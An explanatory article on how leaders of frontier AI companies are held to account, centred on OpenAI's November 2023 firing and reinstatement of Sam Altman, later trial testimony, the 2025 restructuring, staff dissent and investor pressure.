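# How the leaders of frontier AI companies are held to account: staff dissent, whistleblowing, investor pressure and investigations

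## Who can call the head of an AI company to account

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leaders decide when a new model is safe enough to release and how much computing power goes to safety research, and few of those decisions need outside permission. The job of checking them falls mostly to directors, staff and investors, and occasionally to a court or a state official. The subject drew wide attention in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later.

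Accountability is a relation in which a leader must explain their conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Four questions help to show how well any particular arrangement does this:

- Who learns of the conduct?
- Who judges it?
- What consequence can follow?
- Who can block the process?

The people who learn about a leader's conduct are often different from those who can dismiss the leader. A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon but may know very little about their conduct, while a newspaper, which has no such power, may learn a great deal. The leader in question is frequently the person best placed to block the process, because they control much of what everyone else can see.

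### What a board does, and what it can see

A board of directors is the small group that holds legal authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, approves the largest transactions and can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, usually without having to prove misconduct. Most outside directors have full-time jobs elsewhere. They meet a few times a year and leave the executives to run the company.

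Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which consists mainly of care and loyalty. Care means that they must gather the information reasonably available and consider it before they decide. Loyalty means that they must put the organization they serve ahead of their own interests. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and most large US companies are incorporated, treat a duty to monitor the company as part of loyalty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for keeping itself informed about food safety. Such cases are hard to win, and courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. The duty therefore concerns how a board decides more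 than whether it decides well.

The difficult part for directors is getting information, because they see the company largely through papers that management prepares. Executives draft the slides, propose the agenda and choose who presents, so the person being judged supplies most of the evidence. A suspicious director can ask for documents, talk to staff or hire a lawyer, but has to know what to ask for. Even the executives of a frontier AI company may not know about dangerous capabilities, which can arise unpredictably and go undetected, as Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

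Schuett's remedy is an internal audit function, a team inside the company that tests whether its risk management works. The team is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Under the scheme, which Schuett borrows from other industries, the teams that build and sell the product are responsible for its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge those teams, and internal audit checks the whole arrangement. Directors would get a more accurate picture of the risk, and worried employees would have somewhere to take their concerns. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture such a team, and that the benefits depend on whether its members can recognise bad practice.

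### What a private company does not have to do

Schuett writes that most listed companies already work along these lines. Listing also brings other checks. A company listed on a US exchange must publish audited accounts every year and a report every quarter, and must tell the market within four business days when its chief executive leaves. Anyone can read these filings, including short-sellers and lawyers looking for misleading statements. Shareholders elect the directors, and those who lose confidence can sell the same day, so bad news affects the share price. Exchange rules also require most directors to be independent, unless a single owner or group controls the company.

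A private company owes the public very little of this. Its investors get the information their contracts entitle them to, often in confidence, and can seldom sell their shares without the company's consent. Its valuation comes from funding rounds whose timing the company chooses. Outsiders therefore have few ways to notice that something is wrong, and employees, who have no vote, know the most about a leader's conduct.

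Listing a company on the stock market does not guarantee that its leaders can be held to account. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes, and Anthropic has divided control between a trust and its founders. OpenAI is still private. Two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined its boards in July 2026. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted the appointments as the clearest governance signal yet that a listing was coming. Altman said in September that the listing would wait until 2027.

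### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, the employees and outsiders who invested accepted a cap on their returns and signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern the business in line with its charitable purposes. Microsoft owned a minority share of a company one tier further down.

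OpenAI's investors got no seat on the board, unlike investors in most start-ups, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The directors also did not owe their first loyalty to investors. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises young companies, told VentureBeat that the board's fiduciary duty was to the nonprofit's mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work). As a further safeguard, most directors were to hold no equity in the company.

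In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were co-founders: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of a Washington research centre. The bylaws let a majority, in this case four directors, remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Newsday explained that week that four people could dismiss the head of the company because the nonprofit was its controlling shareholder.

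Measured by the four questions, the board's check on Altman was unusually strong formally but weak in practice. Four directors could judge him and dismiss him, the heaviest penalty a company can impose, and under the formal rules nobody could block them. But they knew only what he and his staff chose to tell them. The rules also gave no role to the investors and employees the company depended on, who turned out to have a veto.

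### OpenAI since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company and make the nonprofit a separate charity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit under state law, which in OpenAI's case meant "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Neither objected to the revised plan that took effect on October 28, 2025, but both attached conditions.

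The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group when the deal closed, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, not from that 26%. These shares give it alone the right to appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) applies the word "sole" only to the power to appoint. The Group's other shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote and up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group, a former OpenAI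 employee and several legal advocates, had campaigned against the original plan. They worry that investors could remove directors who seem too attached to the mission. But at the initial stakes, if the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about nine in ten of all the other shares would have to favour it.

On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on the Group's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. By contrast, when OpenAI (2024) announced the committee's first version in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors leading it.

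For everything else, the weak point is that the two boards are largely the same people. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the time of the deal, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, and the two bankers who arrived in July 2026 joined both. So if the Group's directors failed to deal with a chief executive's misconduct, most of the people with the power to replace them would be those same directors. Not For Private Gain conclude that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the business, the power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless". They also object to a warrant that will give the Foundation extra shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, because it rewards the Foundation, the safety committee's parent body, for speed.

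Delaware had required the OpenAI Foundation to have at least two directors outside the Group's board within a year. The Foundation appointed the second, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021 and later worked on testing models for the US government. He sits on the safety committee and is only an observer on the Group's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

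The attorneys general still have a role in overseeing OpenAI. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, senior executives must be available to meet that office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes. Although OpenAI is private, the memorandum also adopts several practices of listed companies: a majority of independent directors, audit and pay committees made up entirely of them, and a public report each year. But the Group's board decides who counts as independent. The attorney general has a legal staff, but he entered into the agreement "solely" in reliance on what OpenAI had told his office, so he is judging the company on its own account of itself, much as a part-time director does.

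Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, though it was reversed after five days. The 2025 terms add written promises that a state can enforce in court and a safety committee whose chair does not sit on the company's board.

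### Leaving and objecting

All of these arrangements depend on somebody with knowledge deciding to pass it on. Suppose that a safety researcher at a frontier AI company is writing up a model due for release in nine days. Company policy requires a review of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. She goes looking for the review and finds a ticked box with no report behind it. She has several routes:

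- She can ask her manager or the head of safety to order the review. This is the quickest route. It also leads to people who answer to the chief executive, and one of them may have ticked the box.
- She can use an internal reporting line, if the company has one. Whether her report reaches a director depends on who runs the line.
- She can write to the board directly. At OpenAI, the safety committee could stop the release.
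- She can find colleagues who share the worry and put their names together on a memo, which is harder to ignore and harder to punish.
- She can go to a regulator or an attorney general. Some disclosures of this kind have legal protection, but an official inquiry will probably not finish in nine days.
- She can tell a journalist. The public would then know, though nobody reading the story could order the review, and she may have broken a confidentiality agreement.
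- She can resign, quietly or with a public statement.
- She can say nothing, on the theory that someone more senior must have had a reason.

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who see an organisation going wrong can leave (exit) or try to change it by objecting (voice). Hirschman had seen exit fail to improve the Nigerian railways, though economists tended to expect that a firm would improve if it lost customers. The railways served shippers badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. The shippers who cared most about service, and who would have complained loudest, had moved to the trucks, and public money covered the lost revenue. A safety team can empty out in the same way, with the most worried people leaving first.

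Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, is the attachment that keeps people in place and objecting when they might otherwise have left. It works best when leaving remains possible, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who may go. The threat to leave is credible only if the researcher has somewhere to go, the company would lose something by her departure, and management believes she would do it. Rival laboratories compete hard for people like her, so she probably has somewhere to go. One resignation seldom delays a launch, though fifty might. Her shares weaken the threat, since staff of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a purchase, known as a tender offer. She can also carry out the threat only once, and after leaving she cannot see whether anyone did the review.

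## The memos that reached OpenAI's board in 2023

In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, took worries about Altman to the three outside directors. His seniority meant he had no trouble finding someone to tell, as a junior researcher might, but he still approached them privately and kept the matter from Altman and Brockman.

Most of what the public knows about this comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI had abandoned the company's charitable mission. Lawyers took depositions (questioning under oath before a trial) from Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. The jury in Oakland heard from all four in May 2026, though only Sutskever came in person.

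Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, but they can still misremember. All four had left OpenAI by the time they testified, and Sutskever and Murati had each founded a competing company. Toner had also told part of the story on a podcast in May 2024, when she was not under oath. Sutskever's 2023 document deserves the most caution, because he compiled it to persuade three people and nobody cross-examined him on it for two years.

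### From complaint to dismissal

Murati first tried raising her criticisms with Altman. In a document dated September 30, 2022, which she apparently gave him, she complained of "constant panic" and of priorities that kept changing. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly: "I don't want to find out from others". Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Murati stood by these criticisms under oath.

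Sutskever testified that he had considered acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also said that he prepared his document because the board asked for it, so the headline may overstate how long he spent collecting evidence. In his deposition, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, which gave him such a board.

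Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever reached out to talk about his concerns. The outside directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a document that he testified was 52 pages long. According to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), a blog post on the transcript, a lawyer asked him what action he had thought appropriate, and he answered "Termination."

Much of the material came from Murati. Field writes that, by some accounts, she more or less started the internal conversation about Altman. She passed Sutskever screenshots, text messages and allegations about Altman's time running Y Combinator, a start-up investor, before OpenAI. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, revealed in March 2024 that she had also taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board herself in the weeks before the firing.

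On November 16, 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day, minutes before announcing it publicly. In their public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. In a second statement that Sunday, they blamed his "lack of transparency". They gave no example in either statement.

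The directors had 52 pages but gave the public only one sentence of explanation. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour and called the firing "amateur city".

### What they accused Altman of

Sutskever began his document by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Murati has since made a similar claim under oath. She testified that she was concerned about Altman telling one colleague one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

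Her most specific charge concerned the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed models before release. She said under oath that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the system behind ChatGPT, did not need to go before that panel (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

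McCauley's deposition has the fullest list of reasons for the dismissal. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published the exchange, in which a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had counted:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told directors that the safety panel had approved all of three enhancements to GPT-4.
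- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone out in India without the panel's review.
- He did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He misrepresented the legal department as having excused GPT-4 Turbo from review. McCauley added that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect".

Most of the wording is the lawyer's, and McCauley mostly answered "Yes". She was more guarded about the failure to add a safety expert, saying it had "exacerbated our concerns".

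Other witnesses support parts of the list. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different account, in which she first heard when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified under oath that the board "voiced extreme concern" at the lack of communication. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

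The misquotation of McCauley arose from a paper that Toner co-published in October 2023, which presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Toner said on a podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board, while they were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him (Fortune, 2024). McCauley later confirmed the central fact under oath.

In her deposition, Toner also described three episodes that concern the board's independence. The first began at a dinner, where founders and investors asked D'Angelo how OpenAI's startup fund worked. He emailed Altman and the board, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Altman had not told them, although he sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI.

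In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, because D'Angelo's company had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training such models would disqualify someone. Toner said under oath that she thought Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had become more active.

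Altman also suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea after the three outside directors objected.

The dispute over appointing a safety expert to the board had gone on for months before the vote. Candidates included Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Toner recalled that Altman usually proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock.

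Altman denied under oath that he was dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* records that, when pressed in cross-examination, he answered "I believe so" at one point and "I have heard people say that" at another. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after the crisis, testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors. This testimony bears on Altman's character in general but does not settle whether he misreported the lawyers' advice to Murati, or did so deliberately.

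### What a memo can do for a board

McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board in that position needs a source of information that the chief executive does not control, because asking him more questions cannot solve the problem. Memos from two of his senior colleagues are about as good a source as it will get. The memos included Altman's private messages to Murati about a safety review, which an ordinary board paper would not have contained.

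Still, five of McCauley's six incidents concern Altman's dealings with the board or its members, and the directors had themselves seen at least part of most of these. Only the GPT-4 Turbo item clearly depended on screenshots from inside the company. The executives probably helped most by telling the directors that people who worked with Altman every day had the same complaint. Without that, three part-time directors might have concluded that he was merely careless about keeping them informed. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns.

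A memo can also put small events side by side. Toner said that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior". Almost every incident has an innocent explanation on its own. ChatGPT used technology that OpenAI had already released, and its staff expected a modest research preview, so a busy executive might not have thought to mention the launch. A chief executive can misunderstand a lawyer. Directors will accept such explanations if they hear of one event a year, but they judge the events differently when they read about ten in an evening.

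Ten incidents make a stronger case than one only if they are reasonably independent and whoever chose them did not leave out the occasions when Altman was straightforward. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year and had no duty to include the other side. He also kept the document from Altman, who would have supplied it.

Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify as an expert witness. He said a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and falsely reporting that none was required, even if the model proved safe. His opinion relied on facts that Musk's side still had to prove (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

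### Where the memo was weak

The 52 pages drew on few sources. Sutskever said in his deposition that most of his screenshots came from Murati, so there were fewer witnesses than the number of items suggested. In November 2023 the directors had only their own experience and the accounts of two executives. By May 2026, according to DW, Musk's lawyer could cite seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy.

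Some of the document was hearsay. Murati had never worked at Y Combinator, so when Sutskever repeated what she had told him about Altman's time there, the directors were reading it at least third-hand. Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". But *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* recounts that he never checked with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, or Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer and a former general counsel. Kwon was well placed to say whether the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo.

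That claim has held up better than Sutskever's handling of it. Murati has sworn that Altman made the statement to her and that it was untrue, which is direct evidence of what he said. She could not give such evidence for the stories about Y Combinator, so a careful reader in 2023 would have assessed the two separately.

The secrecy is harder to criticise. Sutskever sent the document as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not show it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions. So he was worried about the process as well as his own job, and the directors had reason to share that worry. By their account, Altman had already tried to remove D'Angelo and was trying to remove Toner. If he had replaced either with a friend, the four votes would have become three. Toner said on the podcast that many employees also feared retaliation.

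But secrecy also kept the directors from checking the claims with anyone who might warn Altman, and from preparing staff or investors for the decision. The day after the announcement, Lightcap, whom Sutskever had not consulted, wrote to employees that the dismissal had not been a response to "malfeasance".

Both executives then distanced themselves from the board's decision. On November 20, three days after the announcement, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He also signed the staff letter that threatened mass resignations, on which Murati's name came first.

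Sutskever's explanation under oath was "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." This concerns the consequences of the firing, and he has not withdrawn what he wrote about Altman. A sceptic could also see a financial motive, since a text message from Lightcap put the value of Sutskever's vested shares at about $4 billion at the time. In 2026 he told the jury that executives without correct information could not reach "any grand goal". He blamed his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice, although he had signed the decision with them.

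Murati's position is less clear. She testified that Altman had deceived her, that her concerns were "completely management related", that she had wanted him to stay, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Yet during the crisis she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Perhaps she heard the reasons and thought they didn't justify removing him. Toner gave a harsher explanation, saying that Murati had held back to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

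A witness can think a chief executive has lied without thinking he should be dismissed, and the directors seem to have missed this distinction. They could reasonably believe Murati's evidence, but they also needed her to support the dismissal because they were about to make her interim chief executive.

### What corroboration would have required

The directors could have obtained much of the evidence. The joint safety panel should have had records of which GPT-4 enhancements it had approved and whether it had reviewed the test in India, and Microsoft's members could have confirmed them. For GPT-4 Turbo, the directors needed Kwon's account and the full exchange of messages from the company's systems, since a screenshot shows only what somebody chose to capture. McCauley knew what she had said about Toner, so signed notes from her and from the director who heard Altman's version would have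 covered that incident. The stories about Y Combinator required someone who had been there, and if nobody would talk, the claim should have been removed from the document.

Altman also needed a chance to answer. He might have produced a lawyer's email that explained the GPT-4 Turbo episode, or he might have given the directors another false statement, this time in front of witnesses. Either answer would have helped them more than none. It would have been sensible to collect the records first, then hold interviews and leave Altman's until last, so that the evidence was out of his reach before he learned of the inquiry. A lawyer working only for the outside directors could probably have done most of this in a few weeks, though the directors may have judged the risk of a leak too high. A law firm's review in 2024 concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", so the directors' case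 needed to be strong enough to persuade people who disagreed with them.

Sutskever was both the principal accuser and one of the directors judging the accusations, a conflict that no interview could fix. In most disciplinary processes he would have given his evidence and taken no part in the decision. But the outside directors were one vote short of a majority without him, and they lost their majority when he changed his mind.

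Before signing anything, the directors could also have asked Sutskever and Murati whether they would repeat their complaints in front of the staff. Toner testified that after the firing Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the board had mattered. If the directors had learned that on November 15, they would have known they were about to dismiss Altman on the word of someone who would not defend the decision.

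## The staff threat to resign in November 2023

Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's staff to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Three days after the announcement, nearly all of them had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Brockman quit within hours of the announcement on Friday, November 17. Senior researchers Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor then quit too. Nobody had yet publicly offered them another job.

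In a meeting soon afterwards, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled under oath that Toner replied directly that it would be consistent. Her remark spread among the staff, who cited it against the board in their letter.

On Saturday night most employees, including Murati, publicly supported Altman and Brockman, many of them by posting a heart on X. SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, called it "the night of a hundred hearts". The posts took little effort, but they let everyone at the company see who else supported Altman.

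The directors replaced Murati as interim chief executive on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Dozens of employees announced that they were leaving. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group.

Altman and Murati, the chief technology officer, exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. According to Field, he asked her whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, which sought his reinstatement. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

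The letter came out on Monday. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* quotes the signers as saying the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They demanded that every current director resign, that the board appoint two new independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and the former director Will Hurd, and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise the signers "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had a job for each of them. In the next sentence they were firmer and promised to take this step "imminently".

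By 5:10 p.m. Eastern time that day, 738 of about 770 employees had signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 by the end of the day, while another widely quoted count is 745. Either figure is about 97% of the staff.

Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. Early on Monday she texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning, citing Sutskever's signature as evidence. Sutskever later described his change of side to the jury as "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. Employees who were still hesitating must have found it hard to keep trusting the board's decision once Altman's main accuser had abandoned it.

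The three outside directors held out through Monday and agreed terms late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained theirs at that point. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct, which was not among the letter's demands.

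### Why the directors had to believe it

Few people in 2023 had experience building a model like GPT-4, and OpenAI's competitors wanted to hire them. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Murati asked Nadella to show public support for the team so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk.

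Microsoft's offer would have kept the staff together under Altman, with plenty of computing power, while competing offers would have scattered them among a dozen employers. Microsoft's lawyers were preparing papers for a new company by Saturday, and Nadella testified that he wanted to stop recruiters from hiring people away one by one. The new company would have bought the OpenAI shares of anyone who moved. One of OpenAI's co-founders estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026).

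Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave en masse (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She also said that the offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She did not explain why in that testimony, but the reasoning is easy to infer. A director who thought Altman unfit to lead such a company might accept its collapse, but would find it much harder to accept the same people building the same systems under him at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's board would have no say.

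The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for OpenAI shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The Information reported that the sale was in its final stages and could close as early as the next month. According to Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue*, investors had committed up to $1 billion, at more than three times the company's valuation eight months earlier. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to drop. That night the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back. After he returned, CNBC (2023) confirmed that the sale was still on track.

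It is uncertain how many employees would have gone to Microsoft. Business Insider interviewed current and former employees a few weeks later and, according to Wccftech's summary, found that most had not wanted to work there and that the threat was a bluff. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and some doubted that it would. One employee thought that colleagues would have joined Microsoft but left for a smaller AI company at the first opportunity.

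The directors could not safely test whether staff would really leave. If they refused the demands and the threat was real, they would lose the company, and even a partial walkout could have been ruinous if a hundred key people left. Staff who did not want to join Microsoft could have gone to a competitor, which would have been no better for OpenAI.

### How ten signatures become ninety-five

Few employees would want to be the only person to sign a letter demanding that the board resign. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of situation in 1978 with a threshold model. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. The outcome depends on how the thresholds are spread across the group, so two groups with nearly the same opinions can behave very differently.

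An imaginary company has 100 people, and its chief executive has just lost his job. All the numbers below are invented. A promise of a job elsewhere lowers each threshold by 15, or to zero if it was below 15, because people with another job to go to need less of the protection a crowd gives.

| Group | People | Names needed before they sign | Names needed after a job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
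| Willing | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Cautious | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Reluctant | 35 | 70 | 55 |
| Opposed | 5 | never sign | never sign |

Without the job offer, the 10 committed people sign, and the 20 willing ones join after seeing their names. The cautious group is waiting for 40 signatures, so the letter stops at 30, and the board can probably ignore it.

With the offer, the committed and the willing sign immediately, which puts 30 names on the letter. That is more than the cautious group now needs, so they sign too and bring the total to 60. That is enough for the reluctant group to sign, and the letter ends with 95 names. The offer more than triples the number of signatures without changing anyone's opinion of the chief executive.

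The letter could carry the same 95 names whether or not all 95 people want him back. Perhaps they all do, and the groups differ only in courage. Or perhaps only the first 30 want him back, the cautious 30 have no strong view, and the reluctant 35 suspect that the board was right but don't want to be conspicuously missing from the list. A secret ballot could distinguish these cases. The order of signing would help less, since brave people sign early as well as convinced ones.

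A few early signers can determine how far the letter spreads. If 10 of the willing group had learned why the board acted and refused to sign, the letter would have opened with 20 names instead of 30. The cautious group would sign only once there were at least 25 names, even with the job offer, so the letter would have stopped at 20. At OpenAI, Murati and Sutskever were best placed to persuade early signers to wait, but both signed.

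The real letter went from about 500 names to 738 in a single day. A cascade of this kind could explain that speed, but so could several hundred people in California waking up to find a letter they already agreed with.

### What the signatures meant

The best evidence of loyalty to Altman is that some people resigned before it was safe to do so. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, and dozens more followed on Sunday. Altman had also helped choose the staff, since he has told an interviewer that he approves every hire. But if Business Insider was right that most signers did not want to follow him to Microsoft, the majority's loyalty had limits.

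The letter is mostly about the board. According to PYMNTS, the signers complained about the process and the sudden replacement of Murati, and said that the directors had never provided evidence for their allegations. This was a reasonable complaint, given how little the directors had explained to anyone. In the online discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, an outsider who worked in finance suggested how an ordinary employee might have felt: "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?" This explanation fits Murati less well, because she had heard the directors' reasons and still signed first.

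A financial motive is plausible for almost everyone who signed. In a summary of Business Insider's reporting, Best of AI put typical base salaries at $300,000 and up, with equity packages worth about $2 million over four years. Longtime employees, who had the most influence and the most equity, drafted the letter. People who have spent years building a company and own part of it can also sincerely believe that its survival is good for the world. Sutskever, who had far more equity than most, testified that on the Saturday after the firing he was not worried about losing it. Either money or loyalty could have led employees to sign, so their signatures are not evidence of one motive over the other.

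Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. They spoke anonymously, after Altman had won, and nobody knows how many others felt the same. Toner's claim that many staff feared retaliation is consistent with their accounts, though she was on the losing side. One participant in the online discussion, who had no inside knowledge, pointed out that anyone who did not sign would end up on "a public short list of people who don't like the boss". That fear would grow as the list got shorter, because one of 30 people who had not signed would be easier to single out than one of 400.

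Among the explanations for why staff signed, distrust of an unexplained decision has the most direct support, because the signers put it in writing. The directors could have addressed that distrust by explaining themselves. Money and pressure probably did more than distrust to turn a large majority into near-unanimity. The 97% figure doesn't show whether Altman had misled his board, since most signers had never seen the evidence.

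### Letters about military work

Staff at AI companies have also written collective letters opposing their leaders' policies. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked him to cancel Google's part in it and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. The number of signatories later passed 4,000, or about one employee in twenty, and around a dozen people resigned.

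In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year, and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The staff had won most of what they asked for, although the contract brought in only a tiny part of Google's revenue and its leaders had reason to end weeks of bad publicity. Google dropped the pledge on weapons in February 2025.

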